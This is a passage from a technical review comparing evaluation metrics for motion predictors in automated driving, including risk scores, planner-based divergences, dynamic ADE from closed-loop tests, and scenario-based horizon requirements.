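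Shridhar and colleagues calculate $p_t$ by combining the grid squares under the car's footprint as if they were independent, which could understate the danger. If a forecast spreads one pedestrian evenly over 40 squares, at 2.5% each, and the footprint covers all 40, the pedestrian is certain to be in the way, but the formula gives a probability of 64%.

For the test, the researchers chose 99 difficult scenes from real driving, with people who were hard to predict, such as a group playing football in a busy intersection. Human labellers marked 145 pedestrians and cyclists who were likely to affect the car. The researchers then deliberately weakened a predictor by cutting its forecast paths short, and ran it in a simulator as part of a full driving system. Eighteen scenes ended unsafely, and these involved 27 of the marked people.

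The risk score identified the endangered people much better than displacement error did. In 15 of the 27 cases, the endangered person had the highest risk score in the scene, whereas in only 2 did they have the largest displacement error. One pedestrian stepped into the street when they had been forecast to continue along the pavement. Among all pedestrians and cyclists, this person ranked 9th by risk but 120th by displacement error, because the forecast and actual paths were close together. A cyclist who left the road ranked 3rd by displacement error but 108th by risk.

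This is good evidence that the risk score finds dangerous errors, because the unsafe outcomes came from simulated drives, independently of the score. But the test used only one predictor, and its fault favoured the score. It predicted paths that were too short, which leave space uncovered, and $P(\lambda)$ measures uncovered space. The test also ranked people within that predictor's output, so it did not show that a car drives more safely with a predictor whose average risk is lower. Shridhar and colleagues left the comfort score for future work, so they did not test whether fewer false alarms would make the ride smoother.

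### Comparing two plans

A more direct approach is to run a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the output of the module under test, and compare the plans. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) does this for object detection, the step before prediction. Its planner is a neural network trained on 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths from nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 short driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. The planner divides the road into 30 cm squares and gives the probability that the car will be in each square at each moment over about the next four seconds.

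Their score, the planning KL-divergence or PKL, adds up the differences between the two plans:

$$\text{PKL}=\sum_{0<\Delta\le T} D_{KL}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*)\ \|\ p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o)\big),\qquad D_{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the ego vehicle's position, $o^*$ is the true objects up to time $t$, and $o$ is the detected ones. Suppose the planner assigns a 90% probability to driving on and 10% to stopping when given the true objects, and a phantom car detected ahead reverses those probabilities. The divergence for that moment is then $0.9\log 9+0.1\log\tfrac{1}{9}$, or 1.76. A phantom car in a nearby car park doesn't change the plan, so the divergence is 0. The same comparison works for a predictor if recorded future paths replace the true objects and forecasts replace the detections.

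Philion and colleagues compared PKL with human opinion. They added artificial errors to 75 scenes and chose pairs for which PKL and the standard nuScenes score ranked different errors as more dangerous. Online workers agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses, although some of their comments suggest they misunderstood the task. We also can't tell from their opinions which errors would have caused a crash.

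In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020), Guo, Caesar and colleagues applied PKL to every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. The rank correlation between PKL and ordinary detection accuracy was 0.93 across all entries (1 would mean the same order), but only 0.47 among the more accurate ones. Accuracy therefore separates good detectors from bad ones, but a planner-based score would reorder the top of the table considerably. Guo and colleagues did not drive with the detectors, so their study doesn't show which ranking is better.

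Their results also show that PKL depends on the scene. At night, one detector's accuracy fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but its PKL improved from 0.77 to 0.30, possibly because there were fewer objects to plan around. Extreme scenes also produced odd scores. Thirty imaginary cars in a ring 3 metres from the ego vehicle gave a lower PKL than ten did, perhaps because the planner no longer planned a path between them.

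### A changed plan is not always a worse one

If a car can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, an error that makes it switch sides changes the plan a lot and costs nothing. An error that moves the car slightly to one side, into a traffic cone, changes the plan very little and causes a collision. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, use cases like these to argue that a score should measure what an error costs. They work at QCraft, a self-driving company, and their score compares how strongly the planner prefers the best action with and without the error:

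$$\Delta\xi(a)=\big[EU_q(a^*)-EU_q(a)\big]-\big[EU_p(a^*)-EU_p(a)\big]$$

$EU$ is the expected utility of an action, $p$ the true scene, $q$ the perceived scene and $a^*$ the best action in the true scene. The final score is the worst case, the lowest $\Delta\xi$ over all alternative actions $a$.

In their example, a car 2 metres wide is on a road 6 metres wide, with a cone between 2 and 3 metres left of the centre. Hitting the cone has a utility of −10, braking hard has −5 and driving past has 0, so driving on is better than braking by 5. If the perception system puts the cone between 0 and 1 metre left of the centre, the planner calculates that driving on would hit it, and braking becomes better by 5. This 2-metre error shifts the preference for driving on by −10. If the system had instead put the cone between 2 and 3 metres right of the centre, the error would have been 5 metres, but driving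 on would still be better by 5, so the preference would not shift and the score would be 0.

Li and Yang compared their score with PKL by showing ten human drivers 258 pairs of scenes with real perception errors. When the two scores ranked the errors differently, the drivers agreed with Li and Yang's 61% of the time. That lead is modest, and the study again measured people's opinions.

Li and Yang trained a detector for 15 passes through its data, and the conventional nuScenes score tended to keep rising until the end. Neither PKL nor their own score improved significantly after the seventh pass. The later gains in accuracy apparently came in places that hardly affected what their planner would have the car do.

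### Weighting each road user by influence

PKL is also less suitable for comparing predictors for general use because its score depends on a particular planner. A bad score may come from the planner instead of the predictor, and a planner that needs a particular input format favours predictors that supply it. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation*, therefore want a score that does not depend on any one planner. They also want it to distinguish harmless errors from catastrophic ones, and to be practical to compute and easy to interpret.

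Their solution, which they developed further in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021), replaces the planner with a cost function $c$. They learn it from recorded driving by looking for the weights under which the paths that people drove would have had the lowest cost, at least compared with similar paths. They then calculate how much that cost would change if a road user's predicted position moved slightly. This sensitivity, $g_a$ for road user $a$, sets the weight of the prediction error:

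$$\text{PI-Metric}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}} f(a,g)\cdot\text{Metric}(\hat{s}_a,s_a)$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of road users, $\hat{s}_a$ and $s_a$ are the predicted and true paths of road user $a$, and "Metric" can be ADE, FDE or another error measure. The function $f$ turns sensitivity into a weight.

They illustrate it with two vehicles approaching head-on and two forecasts for the other vehicle, both with an ADE of 0.075. One forecast veers into the ego vehicle's path and has a sensitivity of 0.90. The other veers away and has 0.21. The true path has 0.57. With $f=1+\max(0,\,g_a-g_{true})$, the weights are 1.33 and 1, so the weighted error of the first forecast is a third higher. (Ivanovic and Pavone report 25%, which is the gap as a share of the larger score.)

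If safety is the main concern, the method gives extra weight to the wrong error. It penalizes the forecast that veers into the ego vehicle's path, which is a false alarm, but not the one that veers away, which understates the danger. The cause is that the method calculates sensitivity at the predicted position. If that position is far from the road, the sensitivity is near zero, even if the real pedestrian walks in front of the car. Li and Yang make the related criticism that the method infers the whole cost of an error from local properties of the cost function. The risk score of Shridhar and colleagues avoids the problem because it starts from the space that real road users occupy.

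Ivanovic and Pavone learned a cost function with six terms on nuScenes. The term for current distance to other road users received a weight of 11.87, while the term for future distance received only 0.24. When they used the function to reconstruct human drives, including the future term reduced the largest errors, on average, from 63 to 59 cm in one direction and from 70 to 66 cm in the other. Because the function makes so little use of future distance, it is a weak basis for deciding which predictions matter.

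Ivanovic and Pavone also sorted the forecasts of the predictor Trajectron++ by sensitivity. Its most likely paths were most accurate for the vehicles that most influenced the plan. For such a predictor, a plain average over all vehicles understates how useful the forecasts are. The road users nearest to the car, such as pedestrians on the pavement, were often unimportant to the plan, so distance would be a poor substitute for the weights. Ivanovic and Pavone did not compare their scores with closed-loop driving results.

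Weighting separate errors cannot capture how road users' futures fit together. *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (Wang, 2026) isolates this effect using predictors trained to offer six futures for a whole scene, each pairing a path for the ego vehicle with movements for everyone else. In one future the car may go first while cross traffic yields, and in another the car waits. Wang then broke up the learned pairs by matching every ego path with every version of the traffic. The paths themselves and the probabilities for each road user did not change, so scores that rate road users one at a time stayed the same.

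In 1,400 recorded scenes, the change altered the planner's choice in 3.0% of cases. This rose to 8.1% when the planner gave more weight to futures in which the car's own predicted path resembled the plan under consideration. At that second setting, the candidate plans' relative scores changed in 87.9% of cases, but usually not enough to change which plan the planner chose. At the first setting, Wang found no clear difference in how well the plans chosen with and without the change suited the recorded traffic.

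### Mixing error with diversity

A planner approaching an intersection may need several plausible futures more than one precise path. Da, Isele and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, build this idea into a score called ED-Eva, which they presented at the AI conference AAAI. A small network estimates the probability $P_c$ that a scene is critical, and the score is

$$\text{Score}=P_c\cdot\text{GAD}+(1-P_c)\cdot(-\text{ADE})$$

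GAD measures diversity as the average of $\sqrt{\det\Sigma}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the predicted positions, so it grows with the area over which they spread. The score depends mostly on accuracy in a quiet scene and mostly on spread in a critical one.

GAD does not measure whether the extra paths are plausible. Da and colleagues show two predictors' forecasts for the same situation, with GAD values of 0.056 and 0.346. In a scene with a $P_c$ of 0.91, as in one of their examples, the wider forecast would score 0.26 more for diversity, and its total score would still be higher even if its ADE were 2.9 metres worse. They suggest limiting GAD to the distance a vehicle could physically reach, but a vehicle can reach many places where no driver would go.

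They tested the score in closed loop on 9,059 scenarios from nuScenes, with one planner and three learned predictors: MTR, AutoBot and Wayformer. Like Tran and colleagues, they rated each drive on safety, comfort and efficiency together. They calculated correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between the prediction scores and these ratings. They reversed the sign of the ADE so that a positive correlation would mean lower error went with better driving.

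| Prediction score | MTR | AutoBot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE, sign reversed | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
| Diversity (GAD) alone | −0.59 | 0.61 | −0.59 |
| ED-Eva | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Lower error went with somewhat worse driving for all three predictors. ED-Eva was the only score with a positive correlation in every column, but it accounted for only 3 to 7% of the variation in driving performance.

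Each column contains a single predictor, so the correlations run across scenarios. They answer whether MTR drives better in the scenes where its own score is higher. Someone choosing a predictor needs to know whether MTR drives better than Wayformer if its average score is higher, and the two questions can have opposite answers. In this invented example, predictor A is more accurate than B and drives better in both scenes:

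| | Traffic queue: ADE | Traffic queue: driving score | Open road: ADE | Open road: driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 0.2 m | 0.6 | 1.0 m | 0.9 |
| Predictor B | 0.4 m | 0.5 | 2.0 m | 0.8 |

For any single predictor, lower error goes with worse driving, because cars in a queue barely move, which keeps both prediction errors and progress small. Something similar may explain the negative correlations that Da and colleagues found. Lower ADE went with lower efficiency, at about −0.3 for each predictor, but had almost no relation to collisions. These results are therefore weak evidence that more accurate predictors make a car drive worse.

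These results are equally weak evidence that ED-Eva would pick the best predictor, which Da and colleagues define as the goal. Testing that would mean comparing average scores with average driving performance across many more than three predictors. The figures for diversity alone give a reason for doubt, because a wider spread went with better driving for AutoBot but worse driving for the other two. A team therefore could not assume that the predictor with more spread is the better choice.

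### Recorded traffic and the assumed planner

The main objection to offline planning-based scores is that the dynamics gap affects them as it does ADE, because recorded traffic does not respond to the car. Philion and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody reacts within the few seconds they score. ED-Eva avoids part of this problem by testing in closed loop, but that makes it more work to run than an offline score.

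The result also depends on the planner used to compute the score. Li and Yang imagine a car travelling at 14 m/s that fails to detect a stationary obstacle. A car tuned for comfort needs about 30 metres to stop, and one tuned for safety needs about 20. For the comfort-tuned car, they rate missing an obstacle at 30 metres as worse than missing one at 20, because at 20 metres the car would have crashed even if it had detected the obstacle. The safety-tuned car could have stopped in time at 20 metres. Li and Yang therefore warn against comparing scores that come from different planners. Bouzidi and colleagues found in closed-loop tests that a predictor's compatibility with the planner affects how well the car drives, so a predictor that scores well with one planner may do less well with another.

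Even scores that avoid using a specific planner depend on assumptions about how a planner behaves. Shridhar and colleagues assume that the car holds a constant acceleration and stops for anything predicted to be in its way. A real planner might steer around the obstacle, or ignore a prediction that has a 5% probability.

Advocates reply that when a simulation of the whole car goes badly, the fault may lie with the predictor, the planner or the simulator. If every predictor is instead scored on the same fixed set of manoeuvres, they argue, any difference in score must come from the forecasts. Offline scoring also takes far less computation, since Shridhar and colleagues can evaluate thousands of possible manoeuvres in one pass.

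Even a team that intends to simulate can use the score to decide which scenes to examine first. In the Uber test, checking the three people with the highest risk in each scene would have found 24 of the 27 who were in danger, while checking the three with the largest displacement error would have found 10.

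## The case for testing a predictor while it drives the car

A metric that weights errors by their effect on the plan still compares the forecast with a recording, in which other road users were reacting to a different driver. Advocates of closed-loop testing think this is the wrong comparison because the predictor affects what the self-driving car does, which in turn affects what the people around it do. The predictor then has to forecast traffic that no recording contains.

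In the driveway example, suppose the human driver in the recording kept going and the other car stayed where it was. Predictor A forecasts that the other car will pull out, which counts as an error of several metres against the recording. But with A on board, the ego vehicle slows down, the other driver sees a gap and takes it, and the forecast comes true. Predictor B forecasts that the other car will stay, so the ego vehicle keeps its speed and the other car stays. Both forecasts are correct when the predictor is on board, but only B's matches the recording.

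Tran and colleagues, who named the dynamics gap, also ran the main experiment on it.

### The predictor as part of the policy

In robotics, a policy is a rule that picks an action for each situation. Tran and colleagues write the planner as a policy, $\pi(s,M)$, which takes the scene $s$ and the predictor $M$ and returns the car's acceleration and steering. Swapping the predictor therefore changes the car's policy, even if the planner stays the same.

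Let $e_M(s)$ be the displacement error of predictor $M$ in scene $s$. There are then two averages to choose from:

$$\text{static ADE}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\,[e_M(s)],\qquad \text{dynamic ADE}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D_{M,\pi}}[e_M(s)]$$

$D$ is the set of recorded scenes, and $D_{M,\pi}$ is the set of scenes that arise when the car drives with predictor $M$ and planner $\pi$. Static and dynamic ADE use the same error formula, but static ADE is computed on the same recorded scenes for every predictor, while dynamic ADE is computed on scenes that depend on both the predictor and the planner.

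NVIDIA's lane-keeping networks had a similar problem when the car drifted and they received views missing from their training data. A predictor affects the car's motion less directly, because the planner decides how to use the forecast and can reduce the effect of a bad one or make it worse.

### Eight predictors and two planners

Tran and colleagues chose ten predictors. Two elaborate neural networks, HOME and DSP, ran too slowly to drive, which left eight. Four are simple: constant velocity, constant acceleration, and two nearest-neighbour methods (KNN and S-KNN) that look up similar past movements. The other four are neural networks: two recurrent networks (LSTM and S-LSTM), LaneGCN (which represents the lanes as a graph), and the transformer HiVT.

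Tran and colleagues used SUMMIT (Cai, Lee and colleagues, 2019), a simulator designed for dense, unruly traffic on real street maps, such as a complicated roundabout in Swindon, England. They recorded 59,944 scenarios in it, trained the predictors on 80% of them and measured static ADE on the rest. Because the recorded traffic was also simulated, differences between real and simulated people can't explain a mismatch between static ADE and driving performance.

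Each experiment then ran every predictor through 50 scenarios, in which the car followed a 50-metre path among pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. The planner controlled only the speed, up to 6 m/s, while a separate routine steered along the path, so the car could brake for a pedestrian but not swerve.

One planner, RVO (reciprocal velocity obstacles), uses each road user's predicted motion to rule out velocities that would lead to a collision, assuming that the other road user will do half of the avoiding. From the remaining velocities, it picks the one closest to the car's target speed and direction. It uses one forecast per time step and doesn't account for the possibility that the forecast is wrong.

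The other planner, DESPOT, searches a tree of possible futures. At every step, it can accelerate by 3 m/s², brake by 3 m/s² or hold its speed, and it uses the predictor to forecast how traffic would continue after each choice. It allows for uncertainty about what people intend. It also penalises collisions, slowness and braking: 25,500 points for a collision at 5 m/s, 2 points a step for driving at half the top speed, and 0.1 points for each braking action.

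The first experiment gave every predictor as much computing time as it needed. With RVO, the results were as follows, with all scores running from 0 to 1:

| Predictor | Static ADE (m) | Safety | Speed | Comfort | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 0.637 | 0.849 | 0.682 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| HiVT | 0.692 | 0.871 | 0.661 | 0.766 | 0.766 |
| LSTM | 0.859 | 0.851 | 0.605 | 0.634 | 0.697 |
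| S-LSTM | 0.963 | 0.844 | 0.630 | 0.638 | 0.704 |
| Constant acceleration | 1.005 | 0.870 | 0.652 | 0.802 | 0.775 |
| Constant velocity | 1.020 | 0.828 | 0.620 | 0.763 | 0.737 |
| KNN | 1.291 | 0.847 | 0.606 | 0.785 | 0.746 |
| S-KNN | 1.309 | 0.872 | 0.638 | 0.786 | 0.765 |

The car drove about as well with the least accurate predictor as with the most accurate one, and it drove best with the constant-acceleration predictor. The correlation between static ADE (average displacement error on a fixed dataset) and the driving score was practically zero. When DESPOT was the planner, predictors with larger errors tended to produce better driving.

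Safety scores range only from 0.828 to 0.872, so the overall ranking depends mostly on comfort, where the two recurrent networks did badly. Static ADE has no correlation with safety either, but its correlation with speed is −0.60, meaning that cars with more accurate predictors tended to drive faster. Da and colleagues found the opposite across scenes for a single predictor.

### Where the 77% and 70% come from

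Dynamic ADE correlated much more strongly with driving performance than static ADE did. Tran and colleagues report that the dynamics gap accounts for 77.0% of the mismatch between static ADE and driving performance with RVO, and 70.3% with DESPOT. If lower error always meant proportionally better driving, the correlation between error and driving score would be −1. The mismatch is the distance from static ADE's correlation to −1, and the percentages are how much of that distance disappears when dynamic ADE replaces static ADE.

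| | RVO | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with static ADE | 0.00 | +0.65 |
| Distance to −1 | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| Correlation with dynamic ADE | −0.77 | −0.51 |
| Distance covered | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| Share | 77.0% | 70.3% |

(The distances are in the study, and the correlations follow from them.)

The improvement for DESPOT is smaller than it looks. Of the 1.16 shift in correlation, 0.65 comes from removing a positive correlation that Tran and colleagues themselves reject as unrealistic. Measured from zero, dynamic ADE moves the correlation only about half the distance to −1, and they call the remaining link "unsatisfactory" for this planner.

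The shares also can't be added together. Tran and colleagues ran the same calculation for other possible causes. Using minADE, which scores the best of several predicted paths, covered 0.70 of the distance for RVO and 0.45 for DESPOT. Added together, the dynamics gap and the choice of minADE would explain 147% of the mismatch for RVO, so the two must overlap. The 0.70 figure also means that, with RVO, a purely offline measure did nearly as well as one that needed a full simulation.

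Another comparison, relevant to weighting errors by their effect on the plan, counted only the road users likely to affect the ego vehicle. This covered 0.17 for RVO and 0.20 for DESPOT, far less than dynamic ADE did. This result favours closed-loop testing, though leaving out some road users is a much cruder method than Uber's risk score or Ivanovic and Pavone's sensitivity weights.

### Computing time

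A predictor also has to be fast. In a second experiment, Tran and colleagues gave the DESPOT planner a fixed time for each decision, after which it had to act on the best plan found so far. At 30 Hz, the simulated traffic moves in real time and the planner has about 33 milliseconds per step. At 1 Hz, it has one second for the same 33 milliseconds of traffic, which is equivalent to running on a computer 30 times as fast.

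| Predictor | Time per forecast | Score at 30 Hz | Score at 3 Hz | Score at 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| S-LSTM | 14 ms | 0.649 | 0.715 | 0.733 |
| HiVT | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | 24 ms | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| KNN | 224 ms | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |
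| S-KNN | 248 ms | 0.530 | 0.633 | 0.677 |

At 30 Hz, constant velocity scored 0.753 and HiVT only 0.616. At 1 Hz, they were almost level, at 0.761 and 0.753. The gap changed because the planner could use a different number of HiVT's forecasts at each rate, while their quality stayed the same.

A simplified search tree shows how a predictor's speed limits how far ahead the planner can search. To compare every sequence of its three choices over three steps, the planner needs one forecast for the first step, three for the second (one for each place the ego vehicle might then be) and nine for the third, or 13 in all. In 33 milliseconds, constant velocity can supply 33 forecasts, enough for three steps. HiVT can supply one, enough for a single step, and KNN can't finish any. In one second, HiVT can supply 41, enough for four steps. The real DESPOT planner samples from the tree instead of searching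 all of it, so its numbers differ, but a slow predictor limits it in the same way.

RVO doesn't have this problem, because it needs only one forecast per step. S-KNN came third of the eight with RVO, but seventh with DESPOT at 30 Hz. Many planners in driving stacks also use a single set of forecasts per step, so a slow predictor probably hurts their performance less than it did in this experiment.

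*Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (Prutsch, Schinagl and Possegger, 2026) points out that the predictor's running time adds directly to the time between seeing something and reacting to it. On the graphics processor that Bouzidi and colleagues used, MTR took 60 milliseconds and its small version took 37. At 15 m/s, a car travels about 35 cm in those extra 23 milliseconds, while the large version's advantage in minADE was 4 cm at best. The two distances aren't strictly comparable, since a planner can allow for a known delay by planning from where the car will be when the forecast is ready. But it can't allow for a pedestrian who changes direction in the meantime.

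Much of the extra time goes into refinement, in which a predictor drafts rough paths and then corrects them in several rounds. Prutsch and colleagues argue that the gains in accuracy are often small for the computing they require. Their own predictor saves time by using the endpoints of its previous forecast to choose which part of the map to examine. A predictor in a moving car always has a previous forecast to use, but a predictor tested on a leaderboard with only one forecast per scene does not.

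Published running times can also be misleading. *SHARP* (2026), which proposes another fast predictor, notes that the usual single-agent test measures the time needed to forecast one road user's motion, while a real car needs forecasts for many at once. A predictor that seems fast enough in that test may be too slow at a busy intersection.

### How much eight predictors can show

Each correlation in the first experiment is calculated from only eight points. With so few, chance alone produces a correlation stronger than 0.71 in either direction about one time in twenty. The −0.77 for dynamic ADE with RVO is stronger than that, but the −0.51 with DESPOT isn't. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from −0.96 to −0.14 for RVO and from −0.89 to +0.30 for DESPOT, so the DESPOT data are compatible with no relationship.

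The finding that static ADE doesn't correlate with driving performance is just as fragile. Without the two recurrent networks, static ADE's correlation with the RVO driving score changes from about zero to −0.31. Waymo's objection about confounded comparisons also applies, because the eight predictors differ in design, number of predicted paths and use of the map. A network that forecasts jittery paths could have a low average error and still give an uncomfortable ride, which might be what happened with the LSTM. But Tran and colleagues checked temporal consistency and found only a weak link with driving performance for either planner.

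Another problem is the safety measure, which counts coming within 1 metre of another road user as a collision. The pseudocode that Tran and colleagues published adds the metre at the front and rear of both vehicles but not at the sides. Under that rule, a car queuing 1.5 metres behind another counts as colliding at every time step, while one that passes a parked van with 20 cm to spare does not. A cautious car that waits in traffic could therefore score worse on safety than an aggressive one.

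The scores are also relative, because Tran and colleagues set 0 and 1 at the worst and best values in their own drives. One extreme drive can therefore stretch the scale and shrink the differences between the others. HiVT's deficit of 0.137 at 30 Hz is large compared with the other gaps in the table, but it can't be converted into crashes or near misses.

Dynamic ADE also depends on how the simulated people behave. In SUMMIT, each of them picks the collision-free velocity closest to its preferred one, which is much the same rule the RVO planner follows. Simple forecasts can do unusually well in traffic like this. *Driving is a Game* (2025) reports that constant-velocity predictions match nuPlan's rule-based vehicles much better than learned predictions do. A later paper on SUMMIT, *SUMMIT* (2020), validates the simulator's motion model by how accurately it predicts recorded traffic, the kind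 of test that Tran and colleagues consider inadequate for predictors.

### Other tests of dynamic error

*From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) tested a neural network called S-GAN and a constant-velocity predictor on a real self-balancing robot moving among real people. The robot crossed a 3.6 by 4.5 metre space at walking pace. In the first condition, three people crossed at the same time and walked naturally. In the second, one person walked straight ahead and did not try to avoid the robot. In the third, a person set off and then suddenly turned back. The robot made 20 runs with each predictor in the first condition and 10 in each of the others.

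S-GAN's errors on the robot were clearly smaller than those of constant velocity when it predicted 20 possible paths: 0.26 m against 0.39 m among cooperative people, and 0.35 m against 0.46 m with the person who turned back. Yet the robot did not approach its goal faster or keep a safer distance than it did with constant velocity. Poddar and colleagues measured these errors during the runs, so they are what Tran and colleagues call dynamic error, and lower dynamic error did not come with better performance here.

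Part of the accuracy gap may come from the scoring, since S-GAN was apparently scored on the best of its 20 paths. With a single path, it beat constant velocity only among the cooperative people and was worse in the other two conditions. The robot also moved at 0.8 m/s and chose a new direction ten times a second, so it could correct for a bad forecast before the error mattered. A car at 15 m/s has much less time to correct.

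The same study shows how much dynamic error depends on the pedestrians around the robot. Poddar and colleagues first ran their robot in a simulator whose pedestrians follow a collision-avoidance model related to SUMMIT's. In that simulator, constant velocity was more accurate than S-GAN, even with S-GAN's 20 paths. In the laboratory, with real people, S-GAN was more accurate. A team that picked its predictor by dynamic ADE in the simulator would have picked the less accurate one for real people, though on this robot the choice made no difference to the driving.

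Two later studies tested cars in simulation. Bouzidi and colleagues measured prediction error at every step of their drives and found that, among the better predictors, this error also did not track how well the car drove. However, their traffic replayed recordings, so other drivers could not react to the car. Da and colleagues also calculated ADE inside the driving loop, but their correlations compare scenes rather than predictors, so they are little help in choosing a predictor.

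None of these studies repeats the original design, with many predictors in traffic that reacts to the car, so they don't refute the original study. But they make it unlikely that dynamic ADE is a generally reliable guide to driving performance. One possible reason for the different results is the type of planner. Tran and colleagues tested a reactive planner and a sampling-based one, and they note that other types may behave differently. Bouzidi and colleagues used planners that solve an optimisation problem.

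### What to measure once the car is driving

A team can't calculate dynamic ADE without running the car in a simulator, and that run also gives it the collisions, jerk and travel times. It can compare those directly to find out which predictor makes the car drive best. The argument for closed-loop testing therefore doesn't depend on dynamic ADE being a good measure. If anything, the argument is stronger if no measure of prediction error tracks driving quality, because then a team has to measure the driving itself.

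Some of the correlation between dynamic ADE and driving performance might also arise because good driving makes traffic easier to predict. A car that brakes erratically makes the drivers around it brake and swerve, which makes them hard to predict. If the car drives smoothly, they keep moving steadily, and even a constant velocity model forecasts them well. Tran and colleagues changed the predictor and measured both quantities afterwards, so their experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of prediction accuracy on driving.

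Dynamic ADE could still be useful for finding faults. When a simulated drive ends in a near miss, the error at each step helps to show whether the predictor misjudged the other car's motion or the planner failed to act on a correct forecast. Dynamic ADE might also save simulation time, because 50 drives may produce only a handful of collisions, while every step of every drive yields a forecast to score. Before relying on it to save time, a team would have to show with its own planner, and with far more than eight predictors, that lower dynamic ADE goes with fewer crashes.

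## The case for letting the application set the criteria

A team can measure collisions, comfort and travel time in simulation, but it still has to decide how much each one matters. In Tran and colleagues' test with the RVO planner, the car was fastest with LaneGCN and most comfortable with the constant-acceleration predictor, while S-KNN had the best safety score by a tiny margin. Their driving score weights safety, speed and comfort equally, but an operator who cared mostly about speed would choose a different predictor from one who cared mostly about comfort.

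Researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology argue that this decision should come first. A team should settle what the vehicle has to do and where it will drive, which engineers call its operational design domain, and work out from that what the predictor must deliver. Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles*, give two examples. Emergency braking depends on accurate forecasts of the next moments, while a system that saves fuel needs accurate forecasts much further ahead. (ED-Eva also changes its criteria, but according to the scene and not the vehicle's job.)

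### One average over very different situations

The 2022 study compares three predictors on Waymo's motion dataset. The simplest assumes constant velocity, and the second is an LSTM that receives only the road user's own past motion. MotionCNN, which came third in Waymo's prediction challenge, also uses the map and the surrounding traffic. It predicts six possible paths, while the other two predict one each.

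Waymo's challenge scores only about 7% of the trajectories in the dataset, which it selects for interesting behaviour. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues scored the remaining 93% as well. The minADE, in metres, was as follows:

| Predictor | Vehicles, challenge | Vehicles, rest | Pedestrians, challenge | Pedestrians, rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 3.89 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| LSTM | 2.03 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
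| MotionCNN | 1.48 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

On the challenge vehicles, MotionCNN's error is well under half that of constant velocity. On the other vehicles, MotionCNN does worse than constant velocity, even though the score counts only the best of its six predicted paths.

Training data explains at least part of this reversal. MotionCNN's developers trained it only on the challenge trajectories, while the LSTM was trained on all the trajectories, so the table is weak evidence about which design is better. It still shows the risk of choosing a predictor by its rank, because the researchers used a pretrained MotionCNN that anyone can download.

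They also sorted the trajectories by type, such as straight, stopping, or detected late. Vehicles that stand still throughout show the effect of the training data most clearly. They make up 53% of all trajectories but only about 0.1% of those in the challenge. On these vehicles, constant velocity has no error, the LSTM has an average error of 3 cm, and MotionCNN has an average error of 63 cm. MotionCNN's minFDE on them, averaged over all the horizons tested, is 1.9 m. The self-driving car may brake for a parked van if the van's predicted path leads towards the car's lane. MotionCNN also does worst on vehicles that came into view only a tenth of a second earlier, with an error of 2.75 m against 1.32 m for constant velocity.

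Average error can mislead even after cases are sorted by type. For vehicles that start from rest, like the car in the driveway, constant velocity has the lowest average error of the three, at 0.82 m, even though it always predicts that a stationary car will stay where it is. It probably scores well because many of these cars wait for most of the eight seconds before they move. Evaluating a predictor for emergency braking would require a measure of whether it predicted the start at all.

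The ranking also changes with the prediction horizon. Constant velocity is the most accurate model for challenge vehicles at a tenth of a second ahead, with an error of 3.4 cm. At 1.1 seconds, its error is 84 cm, about twice that of either network. At 7.6 seconds, its error is 27 m, compared with 16 m for the LSTM and 10 m for MotionCNN.

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues did not drive a car with any of the three predictors. Their results show that an average can hide large differences between predictors, but not which of those differences would affect how a car drives. They recommend measuring safety or fuel use on the whole vehicle if the predictor is meant to improve them.

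### How far ahead a predictor must forecast

The group then applied this approach to one requirement, the prediction horizon. Developers usually take the horizon from their training dataset, but *Prediction Horizon Requirements for Automated Driving* (Muñoz Sánchez, van der Ploeg and colleagues, 2024) derived it from how the car drove.

The researchers simulated a pedestrian crossing from the right in plain view, the scenario behind the most common type of car-pedestrian collision in the accident data they cite. The car approached at 30, 40 or 50 km/h. For each speed, they drew 100 walking speeds around an average of 1.34 m/s and tested 22 prediction horizons from 0 to 20 seconds, for a total of 6,600 runs. Existing predictors would soon be out of date, so they gave the planner perfect predictions, cut off at the chosen horizon. The planner looks for a path that makes progress while keeping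 the risk from nearby objects low.

To measure comfort, they sorted braking into three classes by deceleration: comfortable (up to 0.89 m/s²), uncomfortable (up to 1.89 m/s²) and highly uncomfortable (above 1.89 m/s²). They measured efficiency as travel time compared with the same trip without a pedestrian.

| Car speed | Shortest horizon without collisions | Best travel time | Least highly uncomfortable braking | Most comfortable braking |
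|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.8 s | 8 s | 7 s | 10 s |
| 40 km/h | 1.2 s | 7 s | 7 s | 15 s |
| 50 km/h | 1.6 s | 8 s | 10 s | 15 s |

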